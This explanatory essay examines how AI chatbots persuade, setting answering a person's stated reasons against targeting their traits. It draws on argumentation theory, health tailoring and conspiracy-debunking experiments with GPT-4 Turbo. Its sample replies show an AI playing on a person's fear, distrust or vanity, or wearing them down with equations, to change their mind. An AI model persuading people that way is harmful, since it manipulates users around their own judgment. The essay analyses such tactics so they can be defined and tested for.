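# Answering a Person's Reasons and Targeting a Person's Traits in AI Persuasion

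## Two ways an AI can fit an argument to a person

AI persuasion happens when an artificial intelligence system changes people's beliefs, attitudes or actions, nowadays mostly through conversation with a chatbot. Researchers study it through experiments, some of them very large. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 participants, which tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues. Among the possible uses, Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, mentions moving people away from harmful conspiracy theories and helping them quit smoking, but also steering votes, recruiting for cults and swindling.

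Much of the debate concerns how a system fits its message to a person. A system can answer the reasons the person has given for a belief. It can also use what it knows or guesses about the person's traits, such as age, politics, personality or state of mind, to choose whatever should work on someone like that.

### The jet-fuel example

Suppose a person believes that the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001, and gives the reason that jet fuel cannot melt steel. David Rand, who studies conspiracy beliefs at Cornell University, called this argument a classic talking point in a Wall Street Journal interview that To Vima republished.

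A generic rebuttal takes no account of who is reading or why they hold their belief. It might run: *Hijackers flew two airliners into the towers. Federal investigators spent three years on the collapses and concluded that the impacts and the fires together brought the buildings down.* This fairly summarizes the findings of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that investigated the collapses. It probably won't persuade someone who has the jet-fuel argument in mind, because that argument holds that fire could not have brought the towers down.

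The second reply answers the argument: *You are right that a jet-fuel fire does not melt steel. Steel melts at about 1,500°C, and the fires reached about 1,000°C. But the steel did not have to melt. It loses about half its strength by 600°C and about nine tenths by 1,000°C, and beams that weak sag and buckle under their load.* The 600°C figure is consistent with *Steel Exposed To Fire*, a guide from the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), which reports that steel keeps essentially all its strength until about 600°F (315°C) and about half at 1,100°F (roughly 590°C). The other figures are in NIST's *FAQs* (2011).

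This reply concedes the person's premise. Jet fuel does not melt steel, and NIST never claimed that the steel in the towers melted. The reply disputes the step from that premise to the conclusion. A responsive counterargument is a reply that uses evidence or argument to dispute a stated reason or its bearing on the belief. The person may well raise a further point, for instance that builders coat structural steel with fireproofing. The next responsive counterargument would be that, according to NIST, flying debris had knocked off much of the fireproofing, so the bare steel could heat up to the temperature of the surrounding air while the fires still burned.

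For the third reply, suppose the system guesses from the person's wording that they are anxious and distrust the government. It writes: *It is frightening to think that a few men could do so much harm, and you have every right to doubt what officials tell you. You need not take Washington's word for any of this. Engineers with no stake in the government have looked at the collapses for themselves, and many people find it a relief to let the question go.* The reply appeals to the person's fear and distrust and doesn't mention steel. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes, and then challenges, a psychological theory of why this might work. Popular accounts hold that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy needs for control, certainty, security or a sense of being unique, which implies that a persuader should address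 those needs instead of the evidence. Choosing a message's content or form because of the recipient's traits, in order to persuade them more, is called trait-based targeting.

The second and third replies would suit different groups of people. The answer about the strength of steel would suit anyone who raised the jet-fuel argument, whatever their temperament or opinion of Washington. The soothing reply would suit any anxious and distrustful person, including one whose doubts had nothing to do with steel. One message can both answer the argument and target the person's traits. For example, a system might give the figures for steel but take them from the steel industry rather than the federal agency, because it predicts that the person distrusts officials.

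### What a language model has to work with

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes a reply by repeatedly making this prediction and adding the result to the text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models.

Developers and researchers can shape a model's replies by prompting and by post-training. Prompting means giving the model text, such as instructions, background or the conversation so far, without changing the model itself. Post-training is further training after the main phase, and it changes the model's internal numbers to make some kinds of reply more likely. Companies use it to make models helpful and to make them refuse certain requests. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested models post-trained specifically to persuade.

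Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and the evidence for it, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argue against it. Part of the prompt was the same for everybody and gave the context, the aim of refuting the theory and some instructions on how to behave. The rest contained the person's theory, their stated reasons and how strongly they believed it. For the second and third rounds of conversation, the researchers added the earlier messages. They had also asked participants about their politics and religion, but they don't mention those answers in their description of the prompt. So the model received each person's reasons but no profile of the person, although it could still have guessed at traits from the way people wrote.

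### One word for both

Costello and colleagues call these conversations "personalized". MIT Sloan's press release *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) uses the same word for arguments against the particular evidence that each believer holds. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the persuasive power of current and near-future AI probably comes more from post-training and prompting than from "personalization" or larger models. Simon makes it clearer what personalization means there. He describes research by the UK government's AI Security Institute and others on fitting answers to people's attitudes and demographics, which he reports "did not do very much".

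People call both kinds of fitting "personalized" because both differ from a leaflet or advertisement that is the same for everyone. The word doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so in the jet-fuel example it applies to both the figures for steel and the appeal to fear.

News readers can therefore read both that personalized conversations with AI substantially reduce belief in conspiracy theories and that personalization adds little to AI persuasion. These claims seem to contradict each other, but both can be true, because the first is about answering a person's reasons and the second is mostly about using a person's traits. Public worry about personalized persuasion goes back to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy at the centre of a 2018 scandal over the use of Facebook data to profile voters. Someone who remembers that scandal and knows only the first claim could take it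 as proof that profiling works, though the researchers put no profile into the prompt. It would also be a mistake to infer from the second claim alone that it makes no difference whether a chatbot addresses what you said to it. Rules could be ambiguous in the same way. A ban on "personalized AI persuasion" might forbid a chatbot to explain how steel behaves in a fire, or it might forbid only the appeal to fear, depending on what its drafters meant.

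### How researchers measure persuasion

The usual measure is a rating from 0 to 100, which a person gives before and after reading a message or holding a conversation. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 Turbo condensed each participant's theory into one sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The analysis left out people who rated their theory below 50. The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of the participants to a conversation in which the model argued against the theory, and 40% to a control conversation of the same length about the American medical system, cats and dogs, or firefighters. Afterwards everyone rated the sentence again.

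Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them at the end is very probably due to what the model argued. The control conversation accounts for changes that would have happened anyway. Some people give a high rating on a whim and a lower one twenty minutes later, and because this study admitted only people who started with high ratings, a slight decline was likely. Belief in the control group fell by about 1%. The effect of the persuasion, measured as the difference between the groups after adjusting for people's starting ratings, was 16.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7).

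Reports often give the same result as a fall of about 20%, which is easy to confuse with the fall in points. Points are steps on the scale, whereas the percentage is a share of the starting level. In the group that argued with the model, belief fell by an average of 21% of its initial value, so a person who started at 80 and fell by that percentage would have ended near 63, less sure but still inclined to believe. About 27% of that group ended below the midpoint, against 2% of the control group. The Conversation's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theory rabbit holes?* changed the average reduction into a count of people, reporting that about 20% of the participants had reduced their belief.

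Percentages that compare methods of persuasion can also be hard to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. These increases are relative to the existing effect, so a 51% increase would mean that a conversation that had moved people by 10 points would move them by about 15.

The meaning of a result also depends on the comparison group. When the control group chats about cats and dogs, the experiment measures the effect of a persuasive conversation compared with no persuasion. It cannot show how much of that effect comes from answering the person's own reasons, because a good generic text might have done nearly as well. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two later experiments that included such a text. Some participants read a 15-item fact sheet and others argued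 with a chatbot, which lowered belief five to seven times as much. Even this comparison changes several things at once, since a chatbot also asks questions and holds attention for longer. To find out what traits add, an experimenter has to keep the argument and the format the same and vary only the information the model has about the person.

Costello and colleagues surveyed their participants again after 10 days and after two months to see whether the change lasted, and found no significant return toward their original views. By two months nearly a third had dropped out, in almost equal proportions in both groups. People who had returned to their old view may have been less likely to reply, so the researchers recalculated the effect assuming that everyone who missed the follow-up had gone all the way back to their first rating. They still found a difference of 12.7 points.

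These numbers are provisional. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis did not apply the screening criteria as the manuscript stated, and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis, which they say agrees with the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating it when the notice appeared. A more general limit is that experimenters pay people to talk with a chatbot, and Simon thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

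### Two questions and three meanings of "suppressed"

Anyone who wants AI systems to persuade less, or to persuade only in acceptable ways, faces two questions. The first is whether a chatbot can hold a conversation without answering the person's reasons. If it could no longer respond to the point about steel, it might no longer be holding a conversation about it. The second is whether developers could stop a chatbot from targeting a person's traits while leaving it able to answer their reasons. It would then still explain how steel weakens but would no longer play on the person's fear.

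Suppressing something in a system means making the system stop doing it while its other abilities remain. People use the word for three different conditions, and a claim that is true of one may not be true of another.

The system may lack information about the person's traits. An operator can keep age, party membership and browsing history out of the prompt, and can read the prompt to check that they are absent. But the person's own messages can also reveal traits. Someone who mentions lying awake over what the government is hiding has given the system grounds for both guesses in the jet-fuel example. If that remark is in the same sentence as the argument about steel, the operator cannot delete the sentence without also deleting the argument.

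The system may instead have information about the person but be disposed not to use it. A prompt could instruct the model to give the same answer to everyone who raises the same argument, and post-training could make this its default behavior. One could test for this disposition by varying the hints about the person and seeing whether the replies change. Even a strong disposition can be reversible, because whoever controls the prompt can change it, and whoever can train the model further may be able to remove the default behavior.

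The most demanding condition is that the system cannot recognise anxiety in a message, or cannot write in a way that exploits it, even when someone instructs it to and supplies a full profile. A new prompt would not undo this kind of suppression, but it is also by far the hardest kind to establish. A refusal to write the soothing reply shows only that the model is disposed not to write it. To show that the model is unable to, a tester would have to make a serious attempt to get the reply, through prompting and further training, and fail.

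## Where answering a reason ends and targeting a trait begins

To test whether a system still targets people's traits, a tester has to be able to distinguish that from answering their reasons. The two are easy to tell apart in the replies to the jet-fuel argument, but not in many other replies. A nurse who describes what she saw on her ward gives a reason and reveals her occupation in the same sentence, and any reply to that sentence takes account of both. Cases like hers need a more exact definition of answering a reason, most of which comes from the study of argument.

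### Three ways to attack an argument

The philosopher John Pollock worked for decades on defeasible reasoning, in which the premises support a conclusion that further information can still overturn. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) writes a reason as an ordered pair ⟨Γ, p⟩, where Γ is the set of premises and p is the conclusion. Deductive reasons guarantee their conclusions, while other reasons only create a presumption in favor of theirs.

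The jet-fuel argument is of this presumptive sort. Its premise is that burning jet fuel cannot melt steel, and its conclusion is that fire did not bring the towers down. The link between them, usually unstated, is that a fire that cannot melt steel cannot bring down a steel building. (The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such a link a "warrant", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* mentions his work among the forerunners of Pollock's theory.) The believer then infers that the government staged the attacks.

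Rebutting an argument means giving a reason for the opposite conclusion. NIST's finding that the impacts and the fires together caused the collapses rebuts the jet-fuel argument without addressing its premise or the link between that premise and the conclusion.

Undermining an argument means disputing one of its premises. The main premise here, that jet fuel does not melt steel, is true, so an opponent would do better to dispute another. If the person says that fireproofing protected the steel, for example, the opponent can cite NIST's finding that debris knocked much of the fireproofing off.

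Undercutting an argument means accepting its premise but challenging the link between the premise and the conclusion. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. Then you learn that red lights are shining on it. The lights don't give you a reason to think the object is another color, but they mean you can no longer infer its color from how it looks. In Pollock's terms, an undercutter denies that the premise would be true only if the conclusion were true. The reply about the strength of steel does this by describing a fire that brings a building down without melting any steel.

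Pollock recognized only two kinds of attack, rebutting and undercutting. Prakken and Horty, in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, date his distinction between them to 1970 and explain that only defeasible inferences can be defeated in his system. Later formal work added attacks on premises. Modgil and Prakken, in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, represent arguments as trees, with premises at the bottom and inferences leading up to a conclusion, and define all three kinds of attack on them.

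In their framework, a rebuttal or an undermining attack fails if its target is the stronger argument, while an undercut succeeds regardless of strength. This helps explain why the generic rebuttal does so badly in the jet-fuel example. Someone who thinks that federal agencies lie will rank NIST's finding below their own argument, so for them the rebuttal fails. The undercut does not have to outrank their argument, although they can still dispute the figures for steel. An undercut also accomplishes less than a rebuttal, because it removes one reason for the belief without supplying any against it. A person can accept the point about steel and still believe in the plot for other reasons.

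Whether a reply undermines or undercuts an argument depends partly on how one writes the argument down. If the person states that a fire has to melt steel to bring down a steel building, that link becomes a premise, and the same figures now undermine it. Modgil and Prakken discuss a proposal to treat every attack on an inference this way, by adding premises such as "witnesses normally speak the truth". Some theorists object that this translation gives counterintuitive results. The dispute does not affect the distinction between answering reasons and targeting traits, because replies that undermine or undercut a stated reason are both responsive counterarguments.

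### What counts as a stated reason

In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed recording who has said what in a conversation by giving each speaker a commitment store, a list of the statements that the others may hold the speaker to. Speakers add to their stores by asserting something or accepting what someone else asserts, and remove a statement by retracting it. They are committed to what they say even when they only half believe it, because the store does not record private beliefs.

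Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). They distinguished assertions, which a speaker must defend if challenged, from concessions, which a speaker only lets the other side use. They also included commitments the speaker has never voiced and may not be aware of, which they called the dark side of the commitment store.

The person's stated reasons are then the assertions in their store that they offered to support the belief. A concession such as "I agree that the planes were real" is not a reason for believing in a plot, though a reply may build on it. A system can find both in the transcript without estimating what the person really thinks. If it guesses at an unspoken reason, that reason does not count as stated until the person says it.

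A responsive reply has to depend on what the person said, so attacking a stated reason is not enough. A printed fact sheet that includes the figures for steel might undercut one reader's argument. But a reader who believes in the plot because of suspicious share trading before the attacks would get the same sheet, so it answers the first reader only by luck.

### The counterfactual test

R stands for the person's stated reasons, T for their traits and M for the system's reply. A language model generates words partly at random, so the same conversation can produce different replies. P(M | R, T) is the probability of each possible reply, given those reasons and traits.

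A reply is responsive if the message M changes with the person's stated reason R while their traits T stay fixed. If the same person had raised share trading instead of steel, they would have received a different answer. A responsive counterargument must also meet the earlier condition of attacking the stated reason. Otherwise, a system could write "What a thoughtful point about steel!" and then paste in the standard fact sheet on some other subject, and its message would vary with R without disputing it.

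A reply is trait-targeted if P(M | R, T) differs from P(M | R), and if the system makes that difference because it persuades. P(M | R) is the mix of replies that goes to everyone who gives those reasons, averaged over their traits:

P(M | R) = Σₜ P(M | R, T = t) × P(T = t | R)

Here is an invented example. Of the people who raise the jet-fuel argument, suppose half trust officials and half do not, and a system chooses among three replies with these probabilities:

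| Reply | Person trusts officials | Person distrusts officials | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures for steel, from NIST | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Figures for steel, from the steel industry | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Soothing reply | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Neither group's column matches the average, so the trait affects the reply even though everyone gave the same reason.

The formula leads to a simpler test, the counterfactual test, in which a tester holds the stated reasons fixed, changes only the trait and checks whether the reply changes. If traits make no difference once the reasons are fixed, every trait gives the same probabilities as the average, so any two traits give the same probabilities as each other. Conversely, if all traits give the same probabilities, the average matches them too. The tester therefore doesn't need to know how common each trait is.

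A standard way to measure the size of the change is to add up the differences between two columns, ignoring their signs, and halve the total. The result runs from 0, for identical columns, to 1, for columns with no reply in common. In the example, it is (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.7.

Holding R fixed matters because traits affect the reasons people give. Anxious people may raise different arguments from calm people, so a system that only answered arguments could still send the two groups different replies. The tester should also change the trait rather than compare real people who differ in it, because people who differ in anxiety probably differ in other ways too, such as how much detail they put in a message.

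A difference on this test does not prove targeting. A chatbot that replies in Spanish to people who write in Spanish is responding to a fact about the person, but the purpose is to be understood. Hence the second half of the definition. A system that targets traits picks the reply it expects to move this sort of person furthest:

m*(R, T) = the reply m that maximizes E[change in belief | m, R, T]

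A system may target a person's traits because a designer instructed it to, or it may do so by searching through candidate replies. It can also target traits without anyone having planned it, if training rewarded whatever persuaded people.

One way to look for the purpose of an adaptation is to keep the two traits the same and change the model's goal from persuading to informing. The model will still use Spanish. If it no longer switches to industry figures, it was switching in order to persuade. If it still switches, the purpose remains unclear, because a model could carry a habit from training for persuasion into conversations with other goals.

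### Three criteria that people run together

People may object to personalized persuasion because the system guessed something nobody had told it, because it used facts about the person instead of the question, or because it bypassed the person's judgment. The first objection is about where the information came from, the second is about its subject, and the third is about how the message works. They often apply together, as in the soothing reply, where the system inferred the person's fear and then used comfort in place of evidence. But each can also apply without the others.

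A message works through evidence to the extent that its effect depends on the person finding the evidence true and relevant. If the person would have changed their mind just as much after learning that the evidence was worthless, something other than the evidence persuaded them. A tester cannot determine this by inspecting the system, because it depends on why the person changed their mind.

How a system learns something is separate from whether the information is about the person or the question under discussion. Somebody may volunteer that they have not slept since they began reading about the attacks, which is a fact about the person that the system did not infer. A system can also guess at something that concerns the question. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) gives the example of a health adviser who wants a student to join a programme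 for giving up smoking. The student is reluctant and does not explain why. The adviser guesses that the student believes either that quitting would bring anxiety about studying and too much weight loss, or that it would bring overeating and weight gain. Both guesses are about the consequences of quitting, which is what the two of them are discussing.

The same example shows that how a system learned about a person is separate from how its message works. If the adviser guesses that the worry is anxiety, they can mention that the programme includes free yoga classes. The guess may be wrong, but the student still gets a relevant fact to weigh. By contrast, a system might tell someone who has said that they are an engineer, "An engineer like you is surely too sharp to fall for the line about jet fuel." That reply works by flattery, even though the system inferred nothing about the person.

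A system can choose a message because of a fact about the person and still give them sound evidence that they can weigh, as with the industry figures. A system could also respond only to the person's stated reason and still persuade by exhaustion. For example, it could answer the point about steel with four pages of heat-transfer equations that the person cannot follow and eventually gives in to.

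The definitions used here do not rely on the criteria equally. A responsive counterargument must offer evidence or argument against a reason that the person stated and that bears on the question. The person need not weigh that evidence, so the pages of equations still qualify. Trait-based targeting depends only on what the information is about and the purpose for which the system chose the message. A message can therefore count as targeting even if the system was guessing or the message consists of excellent evidence.

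### An older division in health communication

Health communication researchers faced a similar problem before chatbots could converse. They call fitting a message to an individual "tailoring." *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues, 2008) divides it into personalization, feedback and content matching. A summary of their work by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Understanding the utility and application of tailoring messages about health* (2009), explains the terms. Personalization, in this narrow sense, tries to raise your attention by conveying that the message is for you, for instance by using your name. Feedback tells you what the sender knows about you, perhaps with a comparison to other people. Content matching addresses whatever keeps you from adopting the behavior, such as missing knowledge, low confidence or a belief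 about what other people do.

The CDC gives a sample message for someone who exercises too little. The message mentions the person's two young children, which the CDC labels personalization. It repeats that the person has trouble finding time and worries about injury, which counts as feedback. Then it lists ways to deal with both problems, which is content matching.

These categories sort messages by what they do for the recipient, so the same category can include responses to reasons and responses to traits. In content matching, the list of ways to avoid injury answers a worry that the person stated, but a message that a sender picks because the person scored low on confidence in a questionnaire responds to a trait. Feedback can likewise repeat someone's reasons or their test scores. Personalization comes closest to trait-based targeting, since the mention of the children uses a fact about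 the person to make the message more engaging. But the parent in the CDC's example wants to exercise in order to be a good role model, so the children are part of the reason.

Later writers have not used the words consistently. *mHealth Apps for Dementia Caregivers* counted an app as matching content if it responded to the kind of information users had asked for, which is narrower than matching by confidence or beliefs. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* contrasts telling people that information is relevant to them with giving them relevant information, such as arguments for eating fruit sent only to people who have said they eat none. According to *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum*, many authors use "tailoring" and "personalisation" interchangeably. It also quotes a standard definition of tailoring that refers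 to "characteristics that are unique to that person", which would fit both a stated reason and a personality score.

Hawkins and colleagues also separated two goals of tailoring. A tailored message can make a person more ready to take in information, or it can act on the beliefs and skills that lead to the behavior. The idea of readiness helps with two of the borderline cases below, acknowledging fear and adjusting the reading level.

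### Borderline cases

The table applies the three criteria to eight cases and then gives the verdict of the definitions.

| Case | Source | Subject | How it works | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reason that reveals a trait ("As a nurse, I saw…") | Said | Question and person together | Through evidence, if the reply concerns what she saw | Responsive if it disputes the observation or its bearing; targeted if it plays on her being a nurse |
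| Recasting an argument in the person's moral values | Said or inferred | Person | Either | Targeted, unless the person raised the value as a reason |
| Arguing from premises that only the listener accepts | Said, if the listener asserted or conceded them | Question | Through reasoning | Responsive if it attacks a stated reason; targeted if the system assumed the premises from the person's group |
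| Answering an unstated reason that the system guessed | Inferred | Question | Through evidence | Not responsive until the person confirms it; targeted if the guess rests on traits |
| Acknowledging fear before giving evidence | Said or inferred | Person | Partly around evidence | A matter of degree |
| Adjusting the reading level | Usually inferred | Person | Makes the evidence understandable | Not targeted if the aim is understanding |
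| Recalling an earlier chat | Said, but elsewhere | Either | Either | Depends on what the system recalls and why |
| Attacking the stated reason on which this kind of person is weakest | Reason said, weakness inferred | Both | Through evidence | Responsive and targeted |

Suppose the nurse says that she saw three patients fall ill within a week of a vaccination. Her occupation is relevant because it let her see the patients and recognize their symptoms. A responsive counterargument is that some patients fall ill in any given week, so she would need to compare hers with unvaccinated patients before blaming the vaccine. That answer would suit anyone who reported the same observation. A reply reminding her that the public trusts nurses and that it would be sad to let people down uses her occupation to pressure her.

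The counterfactual test is hard to apply here, because deleting "as a nurse" also deletes some of the evidence. The best available substitute is to change only the parts of her identity that don't bear on what she observed. A paramedic who saw the same patients should get much the same answer, and so should a nurse who adds that she is proud of her profession. A neighbor who heard the story second-hand should get a different answer, because the neighbor's evidence is weaker. The line is not perfectly sharp, because it takes judgment to decide how much a change in evidence should change the reply.

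People's reasons are often tied to their personal history. *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), a benchmark for persuasive language models, describes two people who both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent answers only the first person's objection. These memories are both facts about the two people and their evidence about camping. Once somebody mentions the leak, a reply about tents answers a stated reason, whatever else it uses.

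Moral values are a clearer case. Suppose someone opposes a carbon tax because it raises the price of heating. A system predicts from their wording that they are conservative, so it argues that the tax would free the country from foreign oil. If they had made the same objection but seemed liberal, it would have argued that the tax is fair to poorer countries. The reply is trait-targeted under the test because it depends on the predicted trait and was chosen that way to persuade. It may still give the person a good reason to reconsider by their own standards. If the person had said, "What matters to me is that the country can stand on its own feet," the argument about foreign oil would respond to a concern they had raised themselves.

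John Locke described something close to this in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He used *ad hominem*, which today usually means an attack on the speaker, to mean pressing someone with the consequences of their own principles or concessions. If the believer has said that only the steel industry can be trusted on steel, a reply that cites the industry's guide uses a premise from the believer's commitment store. The system would give that reply to anyone who had said the same, so it passes the counterfactual test. If the believer never said this and the system only assumes they think so from the sort of person they seem to be, the reply is trait-targeted.

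Locke also saw that such arguments can show that the listener's views are inconsistent, but not that the speaker is right. A persuader who privately rejects the premise may be insincere, and the counterfactual test cannot detect this.

### Guessing at unstated reasons

Hadoux and colleagues built a system that does much of what the remaining cases describe, and it shows how closely the two kinds of fitting can combine. Its subject was the £9,000 annual fee that UK universities charged students. The researchers wrote 146 arguments and arranged them in two graphs, one for people who wanted to keep the fee and one for people who wanted to abolish it. An arrow from one argument to another means that the first is a counterargument to the second. Participants ticked their reasons on a menu rather than typing them, and the system replied with counterarguments from the graph.

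The system chose among counterarguments using a model of the person's "concerns", the things that matter to them, such as fairness, student finances or the national economy. The researchers asked 110 people to rank these concerns, answer questions about themselves and take a ten-item personality test. For each pair of concerns, they used the answers to train a decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to a prediction. The tree for economy and fairness, for example, used scores for conscientiousness and neuroticism to predict which concern a person would rank higher.

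Before each reply, the system simulated up to a thousand ways in which the dialogue might continue and looked for the choice with the highest reward:

reward = (fit with the person's predicted concerns) × (predicted belief in the system's conclusion at the end)

The predicted belief came from surveys of what other people thought of each argument. The predicted concerns came from the individual's personality and demographics.

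After the opening statement, the system argued against reasons the participant had selected, so its replies were responsive counterarguments. They were also trait-targeted, because two participants who ticked the same reason could receive different counterarguments if one was more conscientious, and the system varied its replies this way in order to persuade. The last row of the table has the same structure. If a person gives three reasons, the system might attack the one about money because people with that personality tend to give way on money. That attack may be as sound as any other, but the system chose it based on the person's traits. A system that instead attacked the reason with the least evidence would choose the same one whatever the person's personality.

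The experiment does not show that the targeting accomplished much. It compared 126 people who used this strategic system with 119 who used a version that picked counterarguments at random. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average change in belief was 0.162 with the strategic system and 0.139 with the random one, or about 2.7 and 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Hadoux and colleagues found a statistically significant change only in the strategic group and called the results modest. A significant change in one group and not in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ. The systems also differed in more than targeting, since the random one left some of the participant's arguments unanswered in 19% of dialogues, against 2% for the strategic one. In dialogues where the system countered every argument the participant raised, the average change was larger with the random version, at 0.203 against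 0.165.

Those dialogues also show that winning an argument is different from persuading someone. Under the usual formal rules, a system wins once it has countered every objection, but the researchers observed that their participants mostly did not behave as though the system had won.

The student who would not explain their reluctance is different because the adviser has no stated reason to respond to. The student may still have a definite reason, which would belong to what Walton and Krabbe call the dark side of the commitment store. If the adviser guesses it from the conversation, or because most reluctant smokers have that worry, the reply is a sensible attempt to answer a common objection, and is neither responsive nor trait-targeted. If the adviser guesses it because the student seems neurotic, and chooses the reply accordingly, the adviser is targeting a trait.

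A system could avoid guessing by asking, "Is it the stress that worries you?" If the person says yes, stress becomes a stated reason, and the answer about yoga responds to it. Hadoux and colleagues preferred predicting people's concerns to asking about every one, because they feared that too many questions would make people lose interest. Their menu had an option for people who disagreed but felt that none of the listed reasons applied. People chose it in about 15% of the strategic system's dialogues, so even a list of well over a hundred arguments missed some people's reasons.

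### Memory, tone and difficulty

A system can use what it remembers from an earlier chat to answer a person's reasons or to target their traits. If the person argued last month that fireproofing had kept the steel cool, the system can bring up the argument and ask whether they still believe it. Hamblin's commitment store covers a single dialogue, and people change their minds between dialogues, so the old argument should not count as a stated reason until the person confirms it. If the system instead remembers the person's recent divorce and picks a consoling tone because lonely people respond to it, it is targeting a trait, even though the person told it about the divorce.

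The difference can also lie in how a system searches its memory. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and give a mark called a delta to comments that change it. Their method reads a new post and writes a query about something the post does not mention but that might affect persuasion, such as how the poster feels about government interference. It then searches the poster's old posts for an answer, summarizes what it finds as a profile, and predicts whether a given comment will earn a delta.

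With Llama-3.3-70B, the profiles raised the F1 accuracy score from 0.33 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect. With GPT-4o mini, they raised it only from 0.25 to 0.28. The method only predicts persuasion, but an operator who used it to choose among draft replies would be targeting traits, because it searches for facts about the author that the stated opinion doesn't include. Some of the old posts it finds may also contain reasons the author once gave on the same question, so a profile can mix traits and reasons in one paragraph.

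Reading level depends on the person and affects how much they understand, so the counterfactual test will show a difference. If a system explains the weakening of steel to a twelve-year-old in shorter sentences, the argument is the same and the child can now assess it. The definition of targeting a trait excludes this change because its purpose is understanding. The exclusion no longer applies if the system also drops the caveats because this reader is unlikely to notice their absence. Research on health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information, includes both simpler explanation and attempts to make people more receptive. The systematic review *Tailoring for Health Literacy in the Design and Development of eHealth Interventions* lists one intervention that explained hormone therapy and another that aimed to make smokers more receptive to antismoking information.

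Acknowledging fear is harder to classify. A reply that opens with the melting point of steel would seem cold to a person who has written that they are frightened. "That sounds frightening. Here is what happened to the steel" may only make them ready to read on, which is the readiness that Hawkins and colleagues describe. But it may also make the system seem kind, so that the person trusts the figures more than they otherwise would. A tester can check whether the system gives the same evidence when the person expresses no fear, and whether it still offers sympathy when it has no persuasive goal. Neither check measures how much the sympathy contributed to the person's change of mind.

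The definitions clearly separate answering a reason from targeting a trait when the reason and the trait are separate pieces of information and the purpose of the choice is known. This covers the personality-based choice of which reason to attack, the moral recasting that follows a guess about politics, the premise that the listener has conceded, and the plain change of reading level. The nurse's observation remains a matter of degree because one sentence carries both the reason and the trait. The acknowledgement of fear is also a matter of degree because a single choice can serve both kindness and persuasion. A recalled conversation can be hard to classify for either reason. In these cases, a tester can still measure how far the reply shifts when the trait changes, as in the invented example where the shift was 0.7, but has to judge how much of that shift the person's reasons or needs would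 have warranted anyway.

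## What happens when an AI answers a person's stated reasons

A tester who finds a responsive counterargument in a transcript may still not know whether it changed anyone's mind. Most of the evidence that such replies persuade people comes from experiments on conspiracy beliefs. One group ran most of these experiments: Thomas Costello of Carnegie Mellon University, Gordon Pennycook of Cornell, and David Rand of Cornell and MIT.

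### The 2024 experiments

Debunking had a poor record with people who already believed a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues suspected that debunkers had been answering the wrong points. Committed believers often know their subject well enough to out-argue a skeptic, and two people who believe the same theory may rely on different evidence. A prepared rebuttal of the theory in general may not address either person's evidence. A language model can draw on information about almost any theory and answer whatever a particular believer brings up, so the researchers could use one to test their idea.

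Participants in the first of the two experiments began by rating 15 well-known conspiracy theories. Each then wrote the account of their own theory and evidence described earlier, and GPT-4 Turbo received it as if it were the participant's first message. Three rounds of conversation followed, taking 8.4 minutes on average. The researchers also offered this kind of conversation on a public website, DebunkBot. They prompted the model there to write a reply that would persuade the person "based on their reasoning", according to the copy of the prompt in *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025).

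The Los Angeles Times (2024) describes one such reply. A participant believed that someone had killed Princess Diana so that Prince Charles could remarry. The model pointed out that eight years passed between the crash and the wedding. In Pollock's terms this is an undercut, because the model granted that Charles remarried but disputed that the marriage explains the crash.

The second experiment reworded the opening question. It also disabled copying and pasting so that participants could not easily have another chatbot write their answers. Belief fell 12.3 points more among people who argued with the model than in the control group (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 14.7). The difference was 16.8 points in the first experiment and 11 points in a smaller study with less attentive survey-takers.

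These figures come from people's ratings of a summary the model had written from their own account, so a person might have lowered the rating because a detail in the summary was wrong, while still believing in the plot. The first experiment allows a partial check, because about 300 participants had named a theory that closely resembled one of the 15 they had already rated in its standard wording. In that subset, the rating of the standard wording fell by 12 points more than it did among controls.

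The effect did not differ significantly between types of theory. It was smaller for people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, but they still moved by 5.8 points, though the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 11.4. People who trusted AI and public institutions moved more than people who did not. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

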